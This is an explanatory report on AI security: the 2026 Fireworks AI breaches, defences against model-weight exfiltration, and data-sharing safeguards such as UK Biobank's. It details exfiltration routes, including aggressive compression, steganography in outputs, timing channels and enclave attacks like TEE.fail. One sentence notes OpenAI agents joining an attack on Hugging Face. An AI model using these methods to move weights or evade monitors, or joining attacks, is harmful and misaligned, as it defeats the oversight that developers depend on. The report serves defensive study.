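Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's updated notice of 9 November about them. In the first intrusion, the attackers used Fireworks' own internal credentials. Later that month, an intruder got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Fireworks attributes the first attack to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group.

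*警惕AI資安風險*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), also summarises the notice and compares it with the company's first disclosure. The remaining details come from the timelines of two customers, Uber (da Costa, *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor*) and Notion (UA.News, *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*).

| Date (2026) | What happened |
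|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers unauthorised use of its internal credentials |
| 7 October | Fireworks starts notifying customers; its first disclosure reports no detected access to their models or datasets |
| 9 October | Fireworks alerts Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 13 October | Uber determines that the attackers reached personal information |
| 23 October | A security incident occurs at Fireworks' cloud provider |
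| 24 October | An intruder uses that incident to reach Fireworks' development machines and more customer data |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion of unauthorised access, believing that it involved only synthetic test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that real customer records may be involved |
| 9 November | Fireworks' updated notice includes customers' datasets and incomplete model weights |

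Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* dates the attack to 9 October. Fireworks discovered the attack three days earlier, so 9 October is more likely the day Uber heard about it.

Fireworks' early statements were too optimistic. It initially detected no access to customers' datasets, but within a week Uber had determined that personal information was involved. The later assurance about synthetic data lasted four days. Investigators often need weeks to work out what an intruder touched, so these errors need not imply bad faith. But a company's statement that it has found no evidence of theft means little in the first days after a breach, which is another reason to be cautious about the apparent absence of thefts of model weights.

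According to the Russian business publication Инк, Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that the attackers took data including their names, addresses, dates of birth and driving-licence numbers. At Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, the attackers accessed transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected and that most transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer. However, the transcripts contained whatever users had entered, including any passwords.

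UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the attackers accessed tens of thousands of files. That number may be correct, but it is less well established than the categories of data that Fireworks has confirmed.

The company's repairs suggest where its defences had been weak. It replaced credentials, removed privileges that accounts did not need, closed unauthorised network paths and tightened control over its storage. If accounts had had fewer privileges from the start, the stolen credentials would have given access to less. Better separation between development machines and customer data could have contained the second intrusion.

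### Whose weights were they?

The weights belonged to some of Fireworks' customers, according to 林's summary of the notice, but the published accounts do not identify which ones. In its funding announcement, Fireworks (2026) says that companies such as Uber and Shopify train and run custom models on its platform, and that businesses are increasingly building specialised AI on open models. The stolen weights therefore probably came from customised versions of models that anyone can already download.

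How much the attackers gained depends on why the weights were incomplete. If they copied only part of a finished file, the copy may be almost useless. If they took a partly trained model, as UNN's phrase "partially created" suggests, it might run and perform quite well. Or they might have taken only the weights that a customer had changed. Developers often store those separately from the open-weight model they started with, and a thief could download the rest for free.

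The theft of a customised model could be a serious loss for the customer even if the underlying model is public. A competitor who obtained it would get some of the benefit of the customer's data and expertise without doing the work. The theft would probably make little difference to public safety, unless the customisation gave the model a dangerous ability that the open version lacked.

The safety report's finding now needs a qualification. A company has publicly confirmed that intruders gained access to model weights, although this does not prove that they took a usable copy. The finding still holds for frontier models, because none of these incidents involved a confirmed theft of weights that a leading developer had kept private.

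### How one breach led to the next

The damage at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, shows how an attacker can turn limited access into much more. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what happened after the attacker obtained the key.

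The key only allowed reading, but the storage area held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, and some of them included users' credentials in readable form. The attacker used those credentials to get into several of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and found further data and more credentials there. One of these new credentials made it possible to change what Cursor's extension marketplace delivered to users.

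On 29 October the attacker used it to replace Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with a malicious copy that tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to users' computers. Cursor said the copy was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Up to 5,000 developers may have received it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attacker's programming errors made the remote access fail on many Windows and Mac computers, which reduced the damage.

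Cursor's monitoring had detected the earlier activity. The company cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed, but the attacker already had the one that gave access to the marketplace. Replacing credentials works only if the owner knows which ones the attacker has, so after a breach like this one, it is safer to replace every credential the attacker could have read than only those already misused.

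Information from one breach helped with the next in the LiteLLM case too. A compromised scanner exposed the credentials for publishing software, and that software then stole other companies' secrets. TecnoAndroid reports that the security firm Wiz has grouped the Cursor attack with others on AI developers' platforms under the name "Black October", and that the attacks were meant to steal credentials. Criminals can use these credentials to get into other systems, or resell the access they give to AI models.

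Most of the victims had also trusted a supplier whose security they did not control. Uber, Notion and Cursor relied on Fireworks, which relied on a cloud provider. OpenAI was affected by a less serious breach in November 2025 through Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website. OpenAI reported that the exported data may have included names, email addresses and approximate locations, and it removed Mixpanel from its services. Ding's case is the exception, because he did not need to go through a supplier or use a stolen password.

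RAND's rule that suppliers at SL3 should match the organisation's own security would help, but customers can do little to check that they do. A customer has more control over what it gives a supplier and how long the data stay there. Notion deleted its files from Fireworks on 3 November, after the intruders had been inside. Cursor would have lost less if it had removed the credentials from its session records before sharing them, or deleted the 2025 records once it no longer needed them.

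## How can model weights be kept from leaving the servers that run them?

A developer cannot protect the weights of a model that customers are still using by deleting them, as Cursor could have done with session records it no longer needed. Encrypted storage does not solve the problem either, because a busy service constantly keeps the weights decrypted in the server's memory, where an intruder who controls the server can read them.

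A developer therefore needs defences that still help after a break-in. It can store the weights in fewer places, give fewer people access to them, limit how fast data leave the servers, and check outgoing answers for hidden data. Specialised hardware can also keep the weights unreadable to someone who controls the rest of the machine.

### Fewer copies, fewer people and a second approval

A thief can go after whichever copy of the weights is least protected. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that someone who has copied an encrypted backup needs to steal only the key from the main system. A key is typically a few dozen bytes long, so a limit on large transfers would not stop its theft. They also give the example of a training job that saves intermediate weights in a folder that everyone on a shared cluster can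 read.

Many of the protections are routine. A developer can keep a list of every copy of the weights, delete the copies it doesn't need, store the encryption keys in dedicated hardware and log every backup it restores. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend replacing the keys when a model moves from training to serving customers, so that a key stolen during training won't decrypt the copies in daily use.

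A narrow interface can let researchers query, test or further train a model without offering any command to copy the weights file. This lets many people use the weights while very few can read them. RAND recommends such interfaces partly because they ease the disagreement among its experts over how many people should have access.

Under RAND's stricter SL5 list, someone supervises everyone with physical access to the weights, and nobody can recover a lost key by another route. The key rule eliminates the emergency "break glass" accounts that worried RAND's experts, but if the developer loses the key, that copy of the weights is permanently lost. An interface can also have flaws that its designers missed, so from SL4 upward the organisation regularly tries to steal its own weights, by hand and with automated tools.

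An interface cannot rule out every dangerous action, because somebody has to be able to move the weights to a new data centre or change the interface itself. A developer can require two people to approve these actions, so that a bribed engineer or a thief with one stolen password cannot act alone. The second approval helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each would let through one malicious request in ten, together they would let through only one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, but still one in ten if they always made the same mistakes.

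Companies that hand reviews to AI agents weaken the protection those reviews provide. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) warns that one agent reviewing another is a weaker safeguard than two humans doing the work, because agents trained on similar data tend to share blind spots and fall for the same malicious inputs. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face showed how readily AI systems can go wrong together.

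Human reviewers who must approve a constant stream of requests from agents get tired and start approving them without reading them. A developer can reduce that risk by requiring human approval only for the few actions that could expose the weights and designing its systems so that agents cannot take the other actions.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to copy them off the servers. If the operator limits the rate at which data can leave, the theft takes at least as long as the file's size divided by that rate.

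Suppose the weights take up *S* bytes and the thief can compress them by a factor of *c*. The thief then has to send *S*/*c* bytes. If the network lets out at most *r* bytes per second, the transfer takes at least

*T* = *S* / (*c* × *r*) seconds.

A model with 1 trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Sending it at 100 kilobytes per second (kB/s) takes about 231 days. Compressing the file 16-fold cuts this to about 14.5 days. The table shows the same calculation for looser limits and stronger compression.

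| Permitted rate | No compression | 16-fold compression | 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kB/s | 231 days | 14.5 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 35 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 days | 3.5 hours | 33 minutes |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. The theft takes longer if the thief has to leave room for customers' answers or sends less to avoid attention.

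The developer cannot set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an average user of a text service receives about ten pages a day, or 30 kB. At that rate, a connection limited to 100 kB/s could serve about 288,000 people if they spread their requests evenly over the day. If each of them also received one image a day, it could serve about 5,600. Adding half an hour of generated speech per person would reduce the number to about 285, and then adding half an hour of video would reduce it to seven.

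One way to keep the upload limit low is to separate the language model from the systems that produce images, speech and video. Brown and colleagues suggest that the servers holding the language model's weights send only a small stream of data to other machines, which create the larger files. They build on a 2024 proposal for upload limits by Ryan Greenblatt, who also recommended compressing the model's answers before they leave the servers. This allows a lower limit for the same number of customers.

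Popular services are harder to protect because they send out so much data. With 100 million daily users, even a text-only service sends out about 3 TB a day, more than the 2 TB weights file. Each server handles only a small part of that traffic, so an intruder on one server still faces a tight limit on how much they can take. But an intruder on many servers can take a different piece from each. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, a theft that could be over before anyone has time to react. Monitoring therefore has to add up suspicious traffic across all the servers.

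RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that need not interfere with customers, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that whether a low limit is practical depends on the service, since it would suit a text model with a few hundred thousand users but severely disrupt a video service.

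RAND recommends that hardware enforce the limit at SL4 and above, since an intruder who controls a server could switch off a software limit. A hardware limit can't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, so RAND also calls for guards and a ban on personal devices near the machines.

### How far can a thief compress the weights?

Developers already compress models, typically up to fourfold, to make them cheaper to run, but they need the compressed model to work well and quickly without repair. A thief can compress the model further, even if this badly damages it, and then repair it with more training on their own computers.

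Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and originally used 16 bits for each. They replaced groups of weights with the closest matches from a short list of patterns, which takes much less space than storing every number but damages the models. They then trained the compressed models further. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25. AQLM is an existing compression method meant for ordinary use.

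| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | Original score | Score after repair | Score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

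The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 14-fold compression, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold. The repair took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the model's original training text. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair training. The repaired model's ability therefore came from the compressed weights, not from the extra training.

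The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 10.5-fold compression, nearly half of its advantage over guessing. It had only 50 million tokens of repair training, and more might have helped, but the experiment does not show this. The paper's abstract claims 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but these scores support only the bottom of that range, and only for one small model.

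Evidence that weights can be compressed further comes from bigger models. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, stayed close to the originals even when compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold. But they did not test whether the compressed model still worked, and small errors in the weights can add up to large errors in the answers. The 16-fold column in the first table is therefore a more sensible basis for planning today than the 100-fold column, which is a warning about what might be possible.

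The factors of 16 and 100 are relative to a file that stores each parameter in 2 bytes. Developers often run models at 1 byte per parameter or less, and for a 1-byte file the factors are 8 and 50.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft might take if the intruder had to hide the data inside ordinary answers. They assumed a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters, and 32-fold compression, slightly more than they had tested on either Qwen model. They also assumed that the intruder receives the answers through 200,000 fake accounts and can use a tenth of each answer for hidden data, both of which are upper estimates. These assumptions give the following times.

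| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, image, speech and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output affects the speed of the theft even more than compression does. Adding one image per day makes the theft about 51 times faster, because an image file can hold far more hidden data than ten pages of text.

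Shorter thefts are also harder to catch. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *T* is the length of the theft in days. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%, which gives a thief on a text-only service about a 0.25% chance of getting the uncompressed weights out, but an 83% chance if the weights are compressed. These results depend heavily on *p*, which is little more than a guess. If *p* were 1%, the thief with compressed weights would succeed only about 15% of the time.

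The model also leaves out two things that could help the defender. A thief who sends more data each day should be easier to notice, but the model keeps *p* the same however much they send. Compressing a huge file also takes a lot of computing on the developer's own servers, which monitoring might detect.

### Three attempts to make stolen weights less useful

Brown and colleagues tried to make the weights themselves harder to steal. In one experiment, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters so that its weights had fewer regular patterns for a compression method to use. This made compression only 3% to 10% harder, which would add at most about a day and a half to the 14.5-day theft in the example with the 100 kB/s limit.

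They also studied Buck Shlegeris's 2023 proposal to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Parts of a language model multiply two tables of weights together, so the server can alter one table and make an opposite change to the other. If *A* and *B* are the tables and *O* is any change that can be reversed, then (*A* × *O*⁻¹) × (*O* × *B*) gives the same result as *A* × *B*. A thief who copies some of the file on Monday and some on Friday should end up with pieces that don't work together.

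But the product never changes, so a thief can use it to work out a standard form for each piece and line the pieces up again. Brown and colleagues found this easy for a single layer, but much harder for all the layers at once. Adding random noise to the weights made the thief's reconstruction nearly 50% less accurate and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, but they thought a skilled attacker could filter the noise out. This defence might make a thief do some extra work, but a developer should not rely on it.

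One group of researchers preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was running. Adding it takes about a tenth of a second per layer, and it was still readable after a short round of further training. Investigators could use the watermark to identify which server the weights came from, so that the developer can fix the security flaw, but it does not prevent the weights from leaving the server.

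There is little evidence that the mark is durable. It survived training on 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the 50 million to 1 billion needed to repair the weights after compression. Brown and colleagues did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it, and they report no test of whether it survives their own compression method. A thief who compresses the weights to get them out might destroy the mark.

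### Checking answers for hidden data

An egress limit lets answers to customers through, and a patient thief can hide pieces of the weights in them. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking data is called steganography. For example, the choice between "begin" and "start" in a chatbot's answer could stand for a 1 or a 0. Filters that look for strange text would miss this because the answer still reads normally.

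Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting weights hidden in a model's answers by generating the answers a second time. A language model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, request, settings and seed, the model should pick the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of those tokens, and a second computer can find the changes.

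In one design, the server that receives customers' requests records each request, the answer and the random seed. A separate verification server then repeats a random sample of the requests with a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates answers that don't match. Checking takes less computation than answering, because the verification server already has the full text and can examine every position in one pass. The sample can also be small. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

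The match is not always perfect, even on an honest server. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling, and the difference occasionally changes which token is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues sent one request to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 5% of the points in the answers, the text continued in more than one way. When they ran a Llama model on their own machine, this happened at only 0.2% of points. A developer that controls its hardware closely may therefore be able to check its answers more strictly.

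The remaining uncertainty limits how much a thief can hide. If the verification server would accept *A* different tokens at some position, the thief's choice there can carry at most log₂ *A* bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. Without checks, a model with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens could carry 16 bits per token, or 8,000 bits in a 500-token answer. If only 2% of positions allow a choice, and only between two tokens, the same answer can carry 10 bits.

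Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 500 requests taken from real chats. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, their method reduced the information a thief could hide in its output to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example, a service that sends out about 1 TB a day could leak a 1 TB model in a day without the checks, but would need more than 200 days with them.

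This is a limit on what any thief could achieve, and a real one would probably achieve less. However, Rinberg and colleagues tested it with ordinary requests. A thief who controls the fake accounts could look for requests where an unusually large number of next tokens are about equally likely, and nobody yet knows how much that would raise the limit. Many services also use a smaller model to draft a larger one's answers, which saves time but may give the thief more acceptable tokens to choose from.

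The paper gives two different false-alarm rates. The abstract gives 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the charts show the rate in percent. If false alarms were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one at the lower rate, but more than 99% would at the higher rate. At either rate, a single mismatch proves very little, so the security team would have to look for patterns across many answers.

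Rinberg and colleagues assume the stolen weights are random data that cannot be compressed. In their example, a thief who first compressed the file 16-fold would need about 12.5 days instead of 200. Verification works much better alongside a tight egress limit. For the 2 TB model behind a 100 kB/s limit, a 200-fold slowdown would extend the theft from 14.5 days to about eight years with 16-fold compression, or from 2.3 days to about 15 months with 100-fold compression. The model might no longer be worth stealing by then.

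All of this depends on the thief having no other way to send data out. Someone who controls the server could encode data in the timing of its answers, with a short pause for 0 and a long one for 1, without changing their text. They might also reach the internet through an employee's laptop. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending answers at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths, and RAND's SL5 list includes random delays and a constant response time. These measures slow such channels, but it is hard to prove that none remain.

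The intruder must also be unable to control the verification server, predict the sample, alter the records or choose the random numbers. A developer could put the server on separate hardware managed by a different team. That adds another copy of the weights to protect, but the server only has to report whether an answer passed, so its limit on outgoing data can be extremely low.

Finally, the method detects theft but does not by itself stop it. The developer could hold back each answer until it passes the check, but customers would have to wait. Otherwise, the developer has to find the compromised server and shut it down before too much of the weights has leaked.

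### Confidential computing, step by step

The measures described so far don't stop an intruder on the server from reading the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware. The weights typically go through the following steps.

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate key server.
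2. The machine that will run the model starts a protected area, and its processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside.
3. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with an attestation key, which outsiders should have no way to read.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
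5. The software in the protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model, while the hardware encrypts everything it writes to the machine's memory chips. Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so these need a protected mode and an attestation of their own.
6. The protected area encrypts the answer before sending it out, so that only the customer can read it.

An administrator who copies the machine's memory now gets only encrypted data. If an intruder replaces the approved software with a version that exports the weights, the software's fingerprint changes and the key server does not send the key. But attestation shows only which software is running, not whether it is safe. An attacker who takes over the approved version through a flaw also gets the weights.

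RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems, even though several leading developers have endorsed the approach. Manufacturers have no common standard for attestation reports, keys are difficult to manage across many machines, and engineers struggle to investigate faults inside a protected area they cannot inspect.

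### Physical attacks on the protected area

Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology found a way around these protections in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to the machine and a device that records the traffic between its processor and memory. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for the protected area.) The device costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary parts, according to The Hacker News (2025).

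The attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. Once both conditions are met, the attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). An outside hacker would struggle to meet them. A technician at a cloud company could do so much more easily, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from such insiders. The researchers' website, *TEE.fail*, describes the purpose of these systems as reducing the trust that customers must place in remote servers.

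The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's newest protections. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. An attestation key is more useful to an attacker than the contents of one machine's memory, because the attacker can use it to sign false reports. The key server in the fourth step would then receive a report with a valid signature and the right fingerprint, and could send the decryption key to a machine with no protection.

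The problem also affects GPUs. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors as its basis for trust, according to the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek. An attacker with the stolen keys could run AI software on Nvidia's chips without protection while it appeared to be protected.

Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, became public about a month before TEE.fail. Like TEE.fail, both required physical access to attach a device to the memory. According to Schneier on Security, they worked only on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5. Buying newer servers would therefore have protected a company from the first two attacks but not from TEE.fail.

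These three demonstrations show that confidential computing needs physical security around it, although none of them involved stealing a frontier model's weights. A developer with its own data centre can guard the machines, inspect them for added devices and configure its key server to accept only machines on a fixed list. Such a list would make a key stolen from somebody else's machine much less useful. A developer that rents its machines has to trust some of the cloud company's staff to guard and inspect them, although confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

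Some earlier attacks worked without touching the hardware. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's protections that used only software, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. The timeline gives each attack only one line, which is too little to show how exposed a frontier model would be. The attacks are still a reason to keep the egress limit and the monitoring in place even when the model runs in a protected area.

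### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues call for hardware designed to keep weights from leaving. Their July 2026 agenda describes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside. The device would take in requests and return answers, but it would have no command to read out the weights.

Model weights could be kept inside a sealed device that runs the model without revealing them. Banks and other companies already protect secret keys in a similar way, using hardware security modules that can sign a message with a key without ever revealing it. In 2024 RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI as a step towards SL5, its highest security level. These would be harder to build, because signing a message takes little computing power, while running a large language model takes a powerful AI chip, which would have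 to fit inside the sealed enclosure.

One of the main advantages of a secure weight module over confidential computing is that far fewer parts could go wrong. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced protected areas rely on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system or general-purpose software. It would keep weights in a separate memory from requests and answers, with only fixed connections between the two. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple device has certain security properties, which is hardly practical for an ordinary processor.

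Second, the module would resist people with physical access. It would erase its contents if it detected an attempt to open it, and it would have shielding against attackers who measure its power use or electromagnetic signals. TEE.fail worked because the traffic between processor and memory passed through a slot that an attacker could reach. If the module kept the processor and memory inside its sealed enclosure, an attacker would have to break in to reach that traffic.

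Nobody has built such a module yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that protection against the most capable states would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and they expect a complete module to be several years away. Their target is for it to slow the model by less than 10%, but this figure has not been measured. The developer would also need a safe way to update the device and replace its keys, and every update mechanism gives attackers another target.

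Several of the agenda's authors work for companies that sell AI security services. The paper discloses this and links their interests mainly to other recommendations, such as audits and security testing. The experts surveyed for the agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth. That order makes sense for now because developers can already buy hardware for confidential computing, and its weaknesses matter most against attackers who can reach the machines.

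The module would still have to answer questions, and its answers reveal something about the model. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a hardware security module can safely perform, but no comparable work exists for language models. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail in each answer, adding a little noise and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. They still regard distillation, in which someone trains an imitation of the model on its answers, as an open problem that even a perfect module would not solve.

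## How is sensitive data kept from being taken and reused?

A sealed device like the secure weight module would not suit most datasets, because researchers often need to work with individual records, and a dataset usually becomes more valuable as more people use it.

Many people lawfully hold copies of sensitive data. UK Biobank (2026), a charity with health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, reports that tens of thousands of researchers downloaded data for several thousand projects over 12 years. The safety of each copy depends on the security of the computer that holds it.

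Many datasets are also too small for an egress limit to protect. A table with 100 values for each of 500,000 people, at 4 bytes a value, is 200 MB. It would pass through a 100 kB/s limit in about 33 minutes, compared with 231 days for a 2 TB weights file.

Stolen health records can expose patients' private information, and stolen data on dangerous viruses could help someone train a harmful model. Theft is less of a concern for the training data of general-purpose models, which comes largely from public web pages. The main risks with that data are that someone tampers with it, or that the model memorises and repeats private details.

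### What the 2025 guidance protects against

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published advice on these risks, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025. It lists ten practices, and the table covers those that matter most against theft, tampering and reuse.

| Measure | How it works | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
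| Classification | The owner labels data by sensitivity | Sensitive files getting the weak protection meant for ordinary ones | Any attack, unless other controls follow the labels |
| Access control | The system checks who may open each dataset | Outsiders, and staff who don't need the data | An approved user, or a thief with that user's password |
| Encryption | Only someone with the key can read the data | Reading a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer | Anyone for whom the system decrypts the data |
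| Provenance tracking | A signed log records where data came from and every later change | Changes that nobody can trace | Copying |
| Hashes and digital signatures | A hash is a short code that changes if the data change; a signature shows who approved them | Unnoticed tampering | Copying, or data that were false when someone signed them |
| Secure deletion | The owner wipes a drive before reusing or discarding it | Recovery of old files from that drive | Use of any other copy |

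Provenance tracking, hashes and signatures protect the integrity of data, not its secrecy. They matter because tampering can be cheap. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which co-wrote the guidance, explains that some large training collections are lists of web addresses, and that anyone who buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. Buying enough addresses to affect a model often costs about $1,000, though for one collection it costs as little as $60. If the curator publishes a hash of every file, users can detect and discard any files that have been changed.

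Signatures can also limit the damage after a theft. *Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories* (Crawford, Bobrow and colleagues, 2023) describes how hackers stole documents about a COVID-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, altered them and leaked them. If an agency signs its original documents, readers can check whether a leaked copy is genuine.

NSA also advises organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. A chatbot's summary of a patient's file would then get the same protection as the file.

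None of these measures limits what approved users can do once they have a readable copy of the data. Those limits depend on how the owner shares it.

### Three ways to share

| | Download under contract | Tiered access by hazard | Secure research environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A copy of the data | An open file, a controlled copy or supervised use, depending on the hazard | Use of the data on the owner's system, and checked results to take away |
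| What restrains the user | A legal promise | Checks that become stricter as the hazard rises | Technical barriers and a review of everything that leaves |
| What the owner can do about misuse | Sue the user or refuse further data | More for the dangerous data than for the rest | Close the account before more data leave |
| Main cost | Little at first, but the copies are hard to track | Experts must classify the data and hear appeals | Computing power and staff to check results |

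An owner can combine these methods, for instance by keeping only the most dangerous tier of data inside a secure research environment. UK Biobank at first let researchers download data under contract and later moved most of them to its own platform, but in 2026 it found that data had leaked from the platform too.

### UK Biobank's data for sale

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012. Before anyone could download the data, it removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers. Each institution signed a contract that limited how it could use the data, barred it from passing them on, and required it to delete them when the project ended.

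UK Biobank's oversight committee reported in June 2026 that about 1,500 institutions had received permission to download data, and that about 700 with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted it. Some researchers had also accidentally published data when they posted their analysis code on public sites such as GitHub. UK Biobank's contract lets it audit institutions, but an audit cannot prove that a researcher has kept no other copy.

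In 2024 the charity made its cloud platform the default for new projects. Researchers could no longer download the original files, but they could still download their results, and no system checked whether those results contained individual people's records.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One described data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses.

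UK Biobank traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. Two hospitals said that someone outside the project, a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other, had used a registered colleague's account. The third case is still unexplained. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone modified the data before exporting them, but it could not independently verify the hospitals' explanations.

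UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings, and the committee's independent adviser thought the charity might never have learned of them without the tip. Alibaba quickly removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. But a firm working for the charity obtained an extract of what appeared to be real participant data through one listing, so at least one offer was probably genuine.

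Leaving names out of the data reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which someone identified a participant without that person's help, but it accepts that a determined person could do so by combining its data with public information. The committee wants new research on how much the latest AI models increase that risk.

UK Biobank banned the hospitals and closed the platform to everyone on 23 April. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* describes planned safeguards, including manual checks on downloads, two-factor login and automatic logout after 15 minutes of inactivity. In November Caixin (2026), a Chinese news outlet, reported that UK Biobank would reopen the platform in stages and examine researchers and their institutions more closely.

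Two-factor login makes a borrowed password less useful, although a willing colleague can still pass on the second code. The output check matters more because it also applies to registered researchers. UK Biobank says exports like these should no longer be possible once the check is in place. That may be too optimistic, since a checker can miss records disguised as results.

### What a secure research environment needs

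The general idea is to bring the researcher's code to the data instead of sending the data to the researcher. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites working examples in health research, including OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. The paper describes four groups of safeguards.

1. The environment holds only the data that the project needs, and where possible offers a processed form instead of the raw records.
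2. Each project runs on an isolated machine that nobody can reach from the internet, and the operator controls which software the researcher can install.
3. The operator verifies every user's identity, and the institution signs an agreement on permitted uses.
4. Reviewers examine results before they leave. For health data they look for anything that describes an individual, and for pathogen data they would also look for dangerous sequences or instructions.

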